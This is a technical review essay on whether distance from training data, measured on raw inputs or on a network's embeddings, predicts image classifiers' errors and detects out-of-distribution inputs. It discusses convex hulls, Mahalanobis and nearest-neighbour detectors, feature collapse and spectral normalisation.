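Adding examples to a training set can bring the nearest one closer to a test question but cannot move it farther away. Wen and colleagues did not measure distance from the training data, but under any fixed measure of distance between texts, every test question must have been at least as close to the data at 2.19 trillion tokens as at 2.17 trillion. A nearest-neighbour test would therefore have rated the model at least as reliable as before, just when the model began to get every answer wrong. The training set had grown by less than 1%, and the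 developers had shuffled the data, so the new text was of the same general kind as the old.

Could the swing be an artefact? Wen and colleagues rule out several explanations:

- They averaged the results over four random seeds and compared the probabilities of the possible answers, so the model couldn't fail merely by formatting its reply badly.
- The swings also appeared in the probabilities themselves, which means that they don't come from counting a tiny change in probability as a change from right to wrong.
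- On ten common datasets, including sentiment classification and maths word problems, accuracy stayed stable over the same training run.
- One further training step barely changed the results, even with a large step size, so the checkpoints weren't balanced on a knife edge. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them.

These controls make random noise an unlikely explanation. They don't establish the cause, because a single step is weak evidence of the combined effect of all the steps in 20 billion tokens. Wen and colleagues think general methods and shallow patterns compete for the network's limited capacity, and that recent training data determine which prevails.

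The test is also unusual because it sets two rules against each other, so a modest shift in the balance between them can flip nearly every answer at once. Wen and colleagues chose to highlight the example of the fall from 81% to 0%. Ordinary benchmarks didn't swing like this. Swings did appear in several other tests and in a second family of models, Apertus, but they did not rise and fall together. In a May 2026 blog version of the study, Wen and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.43 between two datasets that both test whether the model can follow reversed labels for positive and negative reviews.

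The effects can persist through further training. Wen and colleagues took one checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens that had done well on their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that had done badly, and gave both the same further training in mathematics. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the earlier checkpoint then scored 36.3% and the later one 29.8%, even though the later one had trained on more data.

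In a small experiment with the subtraction test, they also continued training from one checkpoint on different selections of the original data. With randomly chosen text, the model kept swinging between the two rules. With text from periods when the original run had moved towards one rule, whether subtraction or the pattern, the model settled on that rule. The order in which a model sees its data can therefore affect its answers, but distance to the training set does not depend on that order.

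## Hulls and distances inside the network's own representation

Pixel distance gives a small shift of the image, which has little effect on most image networks' output, as much weight as a change that alters the answer. A natural remedy is to compare the trained network's embeddings at some layer, either by checking whether the new input's embedding lies in the convex hull of the training embeddings or by measuring its distance from them. If training has made the network insensitive to shifts, a digit and a shifted copy of it will have similar embeddings and count as close.

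Distances between embeddings seem to reflect content better than distances between pixels. In pixel space, the CIFAR-10 test images farthest from the hull are extremely bright or dark. In *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, Yousefzadeh and Mollick found that different images are farthest away in a network's last hidden layer, and they suggest that these images are unlike anything in the training set. They also cite an experiment by Webb and colleagues, who trained a network to continue sequences of simple shapes that vary in size, brightness or position. Its performance tended to fall as the shapes moved away from the hull of the training set.

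### Compressing the last hidden layer

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Bonnasse-Gahot trained convolutional networks and multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. He varied their width or depth to get better and worse models, but always gave the last hidden layer 128 units, so every image had an embedding of 128 numbers.

He suspected that these 128 numbers varied in only a few independent ways. To find out how few, he used an autoencoder, a second network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer, called the bottleneck, and then tries to reconstruct the input. The procedure had three steps:

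1. Train the classifier and freeze it.
2. Train the autoencoder to reconstruct the training images' embeddings through a bottleneck of 2, 4, 8 or 16 units, without using the labels.
3. Replace each test image's embedding with its reconstruction, let the classifier's output layer answer from that, and compare the accuracy with the original.

If accuracy does not drop, the bottleneck has kept the information the classifier needs. Bonnasse-Gahot first checked the method on artificial data with a known number of dimensions. Accuracy returned to its original level once the bottleneck had that many dimensions.

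On the real images, 8 or even 4 units were enough to preserve accuracy, and better networks needed fewer. With 2, 4 or 8 units, almost all test images were inside the hull of the training images, and with 16, about half were. These figures are for the bottleneck's coordinates, not the original 128.

The way a ten-class network chooses its answer makes the small bottleneck less surprising. The network computes ten scores from its last hidden layer with a linear formula, and its answer depends only on the differences between these scores. Nine numbers can specify those differences, so some nine-number summary of the embedding always preserves the answers. However, the autoencoder had to reconstruct the whole embedding, which is harder.

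About half of the images fall inside the hull at 16 dimensions, which is in line with what Balestriero and colleagues found for 10 and 20 coordinates of a trained network's embedding. Among networks with the same bottleneck size, Bonnasse-Gahot saw no obvious relationship between accuracy and the share of test images inside the hull.

### Inside by angle, outside in the plane

Bonnasse-Gahot concludes that these networks interpolate, while Balestriero and colleagues conclude that networks almost always extrapolate. Both can be right about where the test images lie, because they use different coordinates, and a nonlinear change of coordinates can move a point into or out of the training data's hull.

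Take two training points on a circle of radius 1, at 0° and 90°, and a new point at 45°. If we describe each point by its angle, the new point is halfway between the other two:

45 = ½ × 0 + ½ × 90.

The new point is therefore inside the training points' hull. In the plane, however, the training points are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their hull is the straight segment between them, where the coordinates sum to 1. The new point is (0.71, 0.71), whose coordinates sum to 1.41, so it is outside the hull, at a distance of 0.29.

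The bottleneck's coordinates are like the angle, and the 128 activations are like the position in the plane. Bonnasse-Gahot gives a similar example with two units that respond most strongly at different places along a line. A new point that lies between two training points on the line can fall outside their hull when we plot the two units' responses against each other.

Linear changes of coordinates don't cause this problem. Suppose x is the weighted average λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ, and a map multiplies every point by a matrix A and adds a vector b. Because the weights sum to one,

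Ax + b = λ₁(Ax₁ + b) + … + λₙ(Axₙ + b).

If a linear map is applied to the data, a point inside the convex hull of the training set stays inside the hull of the mapped training set, because the same weights still express it as a weighted average of the training points. If the map is also invertible, a point outside the hull stays outside. An autoencoder's map is generally nonlinear, so neither guarantee applies.

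Whether a network interpolates depends on the choice of coordinates, which the hull test doesn't specify. For example, suppose the training points lie on a circle at 10° and 350°. If angles run from 0° to 360°, a point at 180° is inside the hull, though it is on the opposite side of the circle, and a point at 0° is outside, though it is only 10° from each training point. If angles run from −180° to 180°, the training points are at 10° and −10°, so the point at 0° is inside the hull and the point at 180° is outside.

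Nearest-neighbour distance is less sensitive to this kind of smooth bending. In the first example, the new point is 0.79 from each training point along the circle and 0.77 in a straight line. If the training points are one degree apart and the new point is midway between them, both distances round to 0.0087, but the new point is still inside the hull when the points are represented by angle and outside it when they are represented in the plane.

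### Distance against hull membership

With 16 units in the bottleneck, about half of the test images were inside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare the two tests on the same images. He fitted a logistic regression, which models the log-odds that the network classifies an image correctly:

log-odds = b₀ + b₁ × distance + b₂ × inside + b₃ × distance × inside.

Here "distance" is the distance to the nearest training example, and "inside" is 1 for an image in the hull and 0 otherwise. The last term lets the effect of distance differ between images inside and outside the hull.

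Distance was the main predictor of whether an image was classified correctly, with closer images more likely to be correct. For the perceptrons trained on MNIST, being inside the hull also raised the odds, but this effect was unreliable across the other networks and datasets. Images inside the hull were closer to the training set on average, which helps explain why hull membership can seem to predict accuracy by itself. Both inside and outside the hull, correctly classified images were closer to the training data than misclassified ones.

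The same pattern appeared in the original 128 dimensions, and the gap in distance between correctly and incorrectly classified images was larger for better networks. Bonnasse-Gahot concludes that the best networks represent images in a way that puts new ones close to training images, rather than being better at extrapolating.

The perceptrons trained on CIFAR-10 departed from the pattern under some of the distance measures. Bonnasse-Gahot argues that this fits his account because those networks performed poorly. This is plausible, but it also means distance may be least reliable for weak networks, whose users most need a warning.

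He tried three measures: straight-line distance, cosine distance, and distance to the nearest training example of the correct class. The third requires knowing the correct class, so it can help explain past errors but can't flag a new input. The other two can be computed for any input. Their evidence is direct because it concerns individual images, but it comes from small networks and two standard datasets whose test images resemble the training images.

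### Four distances in one score

Since distance from the data doesn't show whether an input is near the boundary between two classes, Yousefzadeh (2023), in *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, combines it with distance from the boundary. He works in the last hidden layer, after a linear change of coordinates, and builds a separate hull for the training examples of each class. The score is

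ambiguity = [ (H + ε)(G + ε) / (B × C) ]^α.

- H is the distance to the nearest class hull.
- G is the distance to the nearest training example.
- B is the distance to the nearest decision boundary, where the network's answer changes.
- C is the difference between the distances to the second-nearest and nearest class hulls.
- ε and α are positive constants, with ε much smaller than 1.

H and G measure how far the input is from familiar examples, while a small B or C indicates confusion between classes. G is useful because a hull can contain regions with no data. Yousefzadeh imagines a medical model trained on patients aged 5 to 10 and 80 to 90. A 40-year-old may be inside the hull but is far from every patient in the data.

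Suppose ε is negligible and α is 1. An image with H = 1, G = 2, B = 4 and C = 5 has an ambiguity of 2/20 = 0.1. One with H = 3, G = 4, B = 1 and C = 2 has an ambiguity of 12/2 = 6, and the model could decline to classify it.

The choice of ε can change the ranking of inputs, although Yousefzadeh states that it doesn't. For example, suppose B × C = 1 for two inputs, one with H = 0 and G = 10 and the other with H = G = 1. Their scores are 0.10 and 1.02 when ε = 0.01, but 11 and 4 when ε = 1.

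Class hulls contain a lot of information about the network's answer. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, Yousefzadeh reports that assigning each test image to the class with the nearest hull gives 94.40% accuracy, compared with 94.37% for the network itself, a difference of three images out of 10,000. This similar accuracy does not show that distance can identify the 560 or so images the network gets wrong.

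Distance from the data could provide information that the network's own confidence doesn't. Yousefzadeh proves that a network must assign high confidence to any input far enough from every decision boundary, whether or not the input is near any training data. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, any embedding at least 5.07 from every boundary gets at least 90% confidence. The hull of the training embeddings has a diameter of 10.4, while the space around it has a diameter of 110, so there is a large region far from the data where the network can be confident. Yousefzadeh claims that the ambiguity measure catches a considerable share of a model's mistakes, but the results section of his paper contains only a note that results will follow.

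### An error rate that grows with distance

If errors become more likely with distance between embeddings, then the average error should depend on how densely the training examples fill the embedding space. Bisla, Saridena and Choromanska, in *A Theoretical-Empirical Approach to Estimating Sample Complexity of DNNs*, use this idea to predict how much a network will improve with more data. They assume that the probability of an error on a new input is

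min(1, distance to the nearest training embedding / δ).

In this formula, the model is always wrong on inputs at distance δ or more from the training data, and wrong half the time at half that distance. A training example is at distance zero from itself, so the formula describes a model with zero training error.

The simplest case is a single dimension. If N training points are scattered at random along a line of length 1, a new point is on average 1/(2N) from the nearest one, so the average error is about 1/(2Nδ). With δ = 0.01, 1,000 training points give an error of 5%, and 2,000 give 2.5%. In d dimensions, the spacing between points shrinks in proportion to 1/N^(1/d), so the error is proportional to

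1 / (δ × N^(1/d)).

Halving the error takes 2ᵈ times as much data, where d is the number of dimensions, which would be impractical if d were the number of pixels. To find the effective number of dimensions, Bisla and colleagues added a bottleneck before the network's output layer, retrained the network, and noted the width at which accuracy levelled off. They used 2 dimensions for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet. These numbers are lower than Bonnasse-Gahot's 4 to 8, probably because Bisla's networks could adapt to the bottleneck, whereas Bonnasse-Gahot left the classifier frozen.

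They estimated δ from networks trained on at most half of the data and then predicted the error for larger training sets. The predictions matched the measured errors well, except for very small training sets. The fitted radii were:

| Data | Network | δ | Standard deviation of the embeddings | δ as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 17.38 | 19.4 | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 0.89 | 9.9 | 9% |
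| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 0.26 | 1.9 | 14% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG16 | 0.26 | 11.1 | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 0.06 | 1.9 | 3% |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 0.34 | 4.5 | 8% |

The standard deviations are for the direction in which the training embeddings vary most. (CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.) On CIFAR-10, VGG16's radius is more than three times ResNet18's, but its embeddings are so much more spread out that its radius is smaller relative to that spread. The larger radius is therefore not good evidence that VGG16 can handle inputs farther from its training data. With all 50,000 training images, the formula gives an error of about 9% for VGG16 and 6% for ResNet18.

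A distance of 0.3 therefore means something different in each network, and δ has to be refitted for every combination of data and architecture. Because Bisla and colleagues fitted δ to measured errors, the large relative radius for MNIST doesn't independently explain why digits are easy.

The experiments compare average error with training set size. A good match supports the formula as a description of the average, but it doesn't show that an image at half the radius has an even chance of being misclassified, because other relationships between distance and error could produce the same average. The formula also assumes zero training error, which didn't hold for ImageNet, although the predictions still worked there.

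### A bound that depends on the number of dimensions

Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, derive a bound from the embeddings of a fixed, trained model. Its main part is

expected loss ≤ average loss on n examples + L × C × n^(−1/(d + ε)).

The loss is a numerical penalty for wrong predictions, d is the intrinsic dimension of the embeddings at a chosen layer, C is a constant that depends on the data, and ε is any small positive number. L measures sensitivity by combining the Lipschitz constant of the remaining layers with the Lipschitz constant of the best possible prediction from the same embedding. The full bound also has terms for random variation, which grows with the diameter of the embeddings, and for information about the answer that the embeddings have lost.

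The proof uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that points must move to turn one distribution into another. A sample of n embeddings is closer to the whole population when the embeddings occupy fewer dimensions. If the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the population is w, and the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, their average losses differ by at most L × w. King and Zeng's inequality applies the same reasoning to single points instead of whole distributions.

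The number of dimensions has a large effect. If we ignore the constants and ε, 50,000 examples give n^(−1/d) = 0.26 for 8 dimensions and 0.98 for 512. Halving the figure for 8 dimensions would take 256 times as many examples, and no realistic amount of data would reduce the figure for 512 dimensions by much.

Reducing the number of dimensions helps generalisation only if the later layers don't become more sensitive. Yu and colleagues narrowed one hidden layer of a six-layer perceptron from 100 units to 10. The intrinsic dimension fell, but the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the later layers rose, and the gap between training and test performance did not shrink consistently. They expect dimension to be the better predictor at the final layer, because no later layers can amplify differences there.

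Their correlations are consistent with this. For five sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, classes with lower-dimensional final embeddings tended to have smaller generalisation gaps. Lower dimension was also associated with higher test accuracy among image models on ImageNet and language models on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Better models may differ in many other ways, so these comparisons don't show that dimension is the cause.

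The bound explains less than the correlations suggest. It requires the n examples to be independent of the trained model, so Yu and colleagues measure dimension on held-out data. But for held-out data, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, already gives a guarantee that doesn't involve dimension. With 50,000 independent test examples, a classifier's measured error rate is within about 0.6 percentage points of its true error rate with 95% confidence, whether its embeddings have 8 dimensions or 512. The gap that needs explaining is between training and test error, and the bound doesn't apply to the training examples because the network was fitted to them and so isn't independent of them.

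### Which layer?

The network computes its answer from the last hidden layer alone, so two inputs with the same embedding there get the same answer, however different the inputs are. This makes the last hidden layer a natural place to look for errors. Earlier layers could also be useful, because later ones may discard the features that make an input unusual and so give it an embedding close to those of familiar inputs.

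Some evidence favours late layers. In a 152-layer ResNet, Yu and colleagues found that the correlation between intrinsic dimension and generalisation error was weak in the early layers and rose sharply after layer 140. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) tests how well networks can separate familiar from unfamiliar images. Most models did best at the final layer, and using a single earlier layer instead brought marginal and inconsistent gains.

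Other studies of unfamiliar inputs found earlier layers more useful. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that some intermediate layers of a CIFAR-10 network consistently detected unfamiliar images better than its output did, though no layer was best for every kind of unfamiliar image. The researchers identified the best layer using labels that marked which images were unfamiliar, and no such labels exist for a new input. Some layers that separated familiar from unfamiliar images well also scored them in the reverse of the expected order, so anyone who used such a layer without checking would trust the wrong images.

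The best layer also depends on what is unusual about an image. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that earlier layers were better for close-ups of textures and for artificially corrupted photographs, which differ from ordinary photographs in fine detail. The final layer was better for two other collections. Adding intermediate layers substantially improved nearest-neighbour detection but didn't help a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance.

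Choosing a layer for a new classifier is a related problem. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) trained simple classifiers on the embeddings from different layers and tested them under distribution shift. On Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, the last hidden layer gave 79.4% accuracy on the worst-performing group, and the layer before it gave 86.7%. Also training on a few examples from the shifted data almost removed the difference, with accuracies of 93.9% and 94.0%. For language models, *Layer by Layer* (2025) reports that some intermediate layer, often one near the middle of the network, beat the last layer on nearly every task.

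Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024), in *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, retrained six image networks on 15 classes and measured how well each layer's embeddings separated five other classes. The best layer depended on the architecture. The vision transformer ViT separated the new classes best in its first third, while Swin, another transformer, did so at its last stage. A network's best layer was usually the same on both datasets they tried, one of photographs and one of Chinese calligraphy.

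High accuracy on the familiar classes did not guarantee good embeddings for unseen ones. On the photographs, ViT classified 97% of familiar images correctly and Swin 95%. Dyballa and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to distinguish five kinds of flower absent from the networks' training data. It reached 90% accuracy with ViT's embeddings but only 67% with Swin's.

Predicting a network's own mistakes is a different task from detecting unfamiliar images, training new classifiers or separating new classes, so a layer that is good for one task may be poor for another. Someone who wants to predict mistakes would do better to test each layer on held-out examples with known answers, as Bonnasse-Gahot did for a single layer, and compare the results.

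### What the trained space costs

Distances between a network's embeddings exist only after training and are specific to that network, unlike distances between a chemist's reaction settings. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 from different random seeds. Each copy would have its own embeddings, so a distance threshold chosen for one might not suit another.

Distances inside the network also depend on the choice of units. Suppose a developer multiplies one coordinate of the last hidden layer by 10 and divides its output weights by 10. The network still gives the same answer to every input, but distances along that coordinate are ten times as large, and an image's nearest neighbour may change. The network's answers therefore don't determine which training examples count as close.

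The embeddings also depend on the training labels, so different labels for the same photographs would produce different distances. Dyballa and colleagues describe a network that learns to tell stags from polar bears by whether the background is foliage or snow. It can fit those labels without representing antlers or claws, so distances between its embeddings might depend little on them.

Distances between training examples are also an unreliable baseline for judging how far a new image is from the training set. The network was fitted to those examples, so their embeddings may cluster more tightly than those of new images from the same population. An ordinary new image can then look unusually distant. Distances from held-out images to the training set are a better baseline.

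Distance measured in a trained network's own representation can help grade the inputs it receives. A developer can't use it before training to predict which data the network will generalise to, because the representation doesn't exist yet. Bisla and colleagues come closest to such a prediction. They train on part of a dataset and predict how far the error will fall when the rest is added. But they assume that the rest comes from the same source, so a developer can't use their method to choose which of two different collections to add.

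## When unfamiliar inputs are mapped next to familiar ones

Distances between embeddings can reveal an unfamiliar input only if its embedding differs from those of the training data. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because a classifier only has to separate its classes and can discard any feature that doesn't help do so.

Suppose each input has two features. In the training data, the first is close to 1 for class A and close to −1 for class B, while the second is between −1 and 1 in both classes. A network that keeps only the first feature separates the classes perfectly, but it maps both the training example (1, 0) and the new input (1, 50) to the embedding 1. The new input is at least 49 away from every training example, while the training examples are at most about 3 apart. Yet the distance from its embedding to the nearest training embedding is zero, so no calculation on the embeddings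 can distinguish the new input from that training example.

Researchers call this feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) explains that a model that is confident near its training embeddings will be just as confident about any unfamiliar input mapped among them. Test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. In *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022), two small networks separated two crescent-shaped groups of points with about 99% accuracy, but only the standard network showed feature collapse.

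The same thing happens with photographs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. When they gave the network photographs of dogs, the embeddings overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, because the training task didn't require it to tell the two animals apart.

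Collapse can also be harmless. If the second feature in the example is the brightness of the background, the right answer at (1, 50) is still A, so ignoring that feature does no harm. But if a value of 50 means that the object belongs to a third class, the network is confidently wrong. The distance between the embeddings is zero in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

### Distance to the class means

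Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than the training data. To test a detector, researchers usually mix a network's ordinary test images with images from another dataset. They often report the AUROC, which is the probability that the detector rates a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Another common measure is the false-acceptance rate (FPR@95), the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

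Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, based a detector on the Mahalanobis distance. It takes in the training embeddings and their labels, and computes the mean embedding μ_c of each class c and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how embeddings spread around their own class means. For a new input x with embedding f(x), it returns

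M(x) = −min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

A low score means x is far from every class mean, relative to the usual spread. Suppose there is one class, and its embeddings have a variance of 4 in the first coordinate and 0.25 in the second, with no correlation. An embedding 2 units from the mean along the first coordinate scores −4/4 = −1. One 2 units away along the second scores −4/0.25 = −16, so it counts as much more unusual. Chemists' leverage is similar, but uses a single centre for all the data.

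For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images, this score had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.899 for the standard baseline, the network's highest class probability. Lee and colleagues raised the AUROC to 0.991 by combining scores from several layers and slightly altering each image to improve its score.

The formula assumes that each class's embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes share the same covariance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming et al., 2022) tested this assumption statistically, and every class's embeddings failed the test.

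### Distance to the k-th neighbour

Sun and colleagues' own detector makes no assumption about the shape of the classes, and it doesn't use the labels. It takes in the training embeddings, rescales each one to length 1, does the same to the new embedding, and returns the distance to the k-th nearest:

r_k(x) = |z − z₍ₖ₎|, where z = f(x)/|f(x)|.

Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet. An input counts as unfamiliar if its distance exceeds a threshold set using only familiar data. They call the method model-agnostic because it works with many architectures, but the distance is model-dependent in the sense used here.

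Rescaling matters because familiar images tend to have longer embeddings, which can put them far apart even when they point in the same direction. For example, a new familiar embedding at (16, 0) is 6 from a training embedding at (10, 0), while an unfamiliar one at (6, 4) is only 5.7 away. Rescaling all three to length 1 changes these distances to 0 and 0.58. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, rescaling lowered the false-acceptance rate by about 61 percentage points.

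Their comparison gave these average AUROCs over five unfamiliar datasets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet:

| Training data | Highest class probability | Mahalanobis | k-th neighbour | k-th neighbour, contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.909 | 0.865 | 0.946 | 0.979 |
| ImageNet | 0.820 | 0.555 | 0.844 | 0.909 |

Contrastive training pulls together the embeddings of images from the same class and pushes other embeddings apart. The Mahalanobis detector's results varied widely between datasets. For CIFAR-10, it scored 0.986 on one collection of scenes and 0.696 on another. For ImageNet, it did worse than guessing on two of the four datasets.

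Searching a random 1% of the ImageNet training embeddings, with k reduced to 10, worked as well as searching all of them. The detector therefore seems to measure the density of training embeddings around a new input, and whether any particular training example resembles that input hardly matters.

Unfamiliar images are harder to detect when they are closely related to the training images. With contrastive training on CIFAR-10, the k-th-neighbour detector accepted 11% of unfamiliar images as familiar on average across the five datasets, but 39% of the images from CIFAR-100.

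### Results from 2025 and 2026

Those scores are now mainly of historical interest, since later benchmarks separate "near" datasets, which resemble the training data, from "far" ones. The original Mahalanobis detectors did badly on these benchmarks. For the version that combines layers, trained on CIFAR-100, *BootOOD* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.47 on near datasets and 0.66 on far ones. *RankOOD* (2025) includes a comparison on larger photographs, in which the Mahalanobis detector wrongly accepted 79% of near images and 62% of far ones, while a detector using the highest class probability accepted 55% and 35%.

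Much of the problem came from the embeddings' lengths. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) rescales every embedding to length 1 before applying Lee and colleagues' formula, as Sun and colleagues had done for nearest-neighbour distances. According to *MahaVar* (2026), which builds on this method, the rescaled embeddings fit the Gaussian assumption better.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) compared 21 detectors on unfamiliar images taken from within ImageNet's own validation set. Some variant of the Mahalanobis score was the best detector, or within 2.3 points of the best, for every network. But no combination of network and detector had a false-acceptance rate below 64.4%. The network that did best on other datasets had an average rate of 21.2% on them and 65.0% on this one. A good score on clearly different images is therefore weak evidence that a detector will detect closely related ones.

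Test sets can also make detectors look worse than they are. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* found that cleaning 11 existing datasets reduced the average false-acceptance rate from 22.6% to 12.2%. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, describes a more drastic case, in which a test on scanned documents used memos as the unfamiliar class although the network had trained on memos. One detector's AUROC was 0.326, far below chance, because it correctly treated memos as familiar. After Balachandran retrained the network without memos, the same detector's AUROC rose to 0.911. AUROC also rose from 0.555 to 0.937 for the Mahalanobis score and from 0.634 to 0.924 for the nearest-neighbour score.

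### Do the detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas won't solve the problem, because a detector based on embeddings can establish only that an input has an unusual embedding, not that it comes from a different distribution. For the network trained without any dogs, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Li and colleagues tested how well familiar and unfamiliar embeddings can be separated in four networks trained on ImageNet. They trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of both, which an ordinary detector does not have, and it still made many mistakes on difficult datasets. They call the remaining error irreducible. That is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might do better, but the error is good evidence that some unfamiliar images are very hard to distinguish from familiar ones once the network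 has embedded them.

Other errors come from features that the network has kept but that don't help detect the unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues reduced the embeddings to between 32 and 256 principal components, choosing the number that worked best for a given unfamiliar dataset. This improved the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, components that helped detect one dataset made detection worse on others, so choosing them required knowing what kind of unfamiliar image to expect.

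Even perfect knowledge of the training distribution isn't enough to decide whether an input is unfamiliar, because the right decision also depends on where unfamiliar inputs tend to fall, which the training data can't show. Suppose, as Li and colleagues do, that familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with variance 1. A distance test flags a value of −3 because it is far from the familiar mean, yet that value is e⁸, or about 3,000, times as probable under the familiar distribution as under the unfamiliar one. A value of 1 is much closer to the familiar mean but is equally probable under both.

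Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs helps only if they resemble the ones that turn up later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "everything else". The network put bottles and cans in that class but failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. These errors fall slowly as networks get larger. Even with DINOv2, a very large model trained on internet images, a linear classifier's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points short of perfect on a closely related dataset.

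Balachandran presents the memo findings as complementary to this argument, since retraining can fix a badly built test but not the limitation that Li and colleagues describe. Balachandran also found a similar gap after correcting the test. Across 19 settings, a classifier given labelled examples could separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, using measurements of how a network responds when parts of it are switched off. Detectors without labels did not close the gap. The measurements often contained the information needed to identify unfamiliar inputs, but finding it required examples of those inputs, which a detector is supposed to catch without having seen any.

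The detectors still often work well on images that differ obviously from the training data, and Li and colleagues accept that they can achieve reasonable benchmark results. But a small distance doesn't guarantee that an input is familiar.

### Keeping different inputs apart

Feature collapse would be impossible if a network had to keep different inputs apart. This requires two positive constants a and b such that, for any two inputs x and x′,

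a × |x − x′| ≤ |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ b × |x − x′|.

The right-hand side is an ordinary Lipschitz bound, and the left-hand side rules out collapse. With a = 0.5, the left-hand side would require the embeddings of (1, 0) and (1, 50) to be at least 25 apart.

Networks with residual connections offer a way to get both bounds. Each residual layer adds its input back to what it computes, so it outputs x + g(x). Spectral normalisation rescales the weights to keep their spectral norm, and therefore the Lipschitz constant c of g, below a chosen limit. If c is less than 1, the change in g can cancel only part of the change in x, and

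(1 − c) × |x − x′| ≤ |x + g(x) − x′ − g(x′)| ≤ (1 + c) × |x − x′|.

These factors multiply from layer to layer. With ten layers and c = 0.1, the two inputs from the example stay at least 17 apart. With c = 0.5, the guaranteed distance falls to 0.05, which is hardly better than collapse. A smaller c gives a stronger guarantee but limits how much each layer can transform its input.

Two well-known methods use this combination. SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, 2020) adds an output layer whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. DDU, the method in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), measures how densely training embeddings surround a new input's embedding. In its experiment, the densities for familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlapped without the constraints but separated completely with them, so no unfamiliar input in that test was mapped to the same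 place as a familiar one.

The guarantee doesn't extend to most complete networks, because no continuous function can turn the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image into 512 without giving some different images the same output. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that the two-sided constraint still reduced collapse in practice, and attributed most of the benefit to the residual connections. Another remedy, training the network to reconstruct its input from the embedding, did not prevent collapse.

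Keeping extra features has drawbacks. In the same study, a digit classifier trained on ordinary MNIST performed worse on coloured digits when it was forced to retain colour. The constraint also preserves some of the distance between raw inputs, so a handwritten 1 and a shifted copy of it must stay apart. The retained features may also be irrelevant to the next unfamiliar input, which is the other source of error that Li and colleagues identified.

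Spectral normalisation also normally requires retraining the network. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) avoids retraining for classifiers. It assesses feature collapse using neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained network to give all images in a class nearly the same embedding.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

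A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would still be an imperfect detector of errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, separate the two by defining a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right:

scope of f = {x : f(x) = the true answer for x}.

The scope depends on the model, whereas membership of the training distribution depends only on the data, so the scope can include unusual inputs and exclude ordinary ones.

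They illustrate this with a ResNet-34 that classifies 93.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. As they brighten the images in three steps, accuracy falls to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Suppose the network receives 10,000 ordinary images and 10,000 from the first step, and a detector rejects exactly the brightened ones. It discards 8,040 correct answers and lets through 630 wrong ones. The data don't determine whether such a small change should count as unusual. If the developer decides that it shouldn't, the detector lets through another 1,960 wrong answers.

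Inputs from new classes are simpler to handle in one respect, because rejecting them never discards a correct answer. A classifier of cats and dogs, for example, can't be right about a frog. But a detector that flags every frog still misses the cats that the network mistakes for dogs.

Guérin and colleagues tested six detectors with two network architectures on 27 unfamiliar datasets, including new classes, altered images and adversarial examples. They concluded that excellent detection of unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety, and that the detector best at it is not necessarily the best at catching the network's errors. They also found that detectors are better fitted without the training examples that the network gets wrong, since a detector fitted on those examples learns to treat similar inputs as safe.

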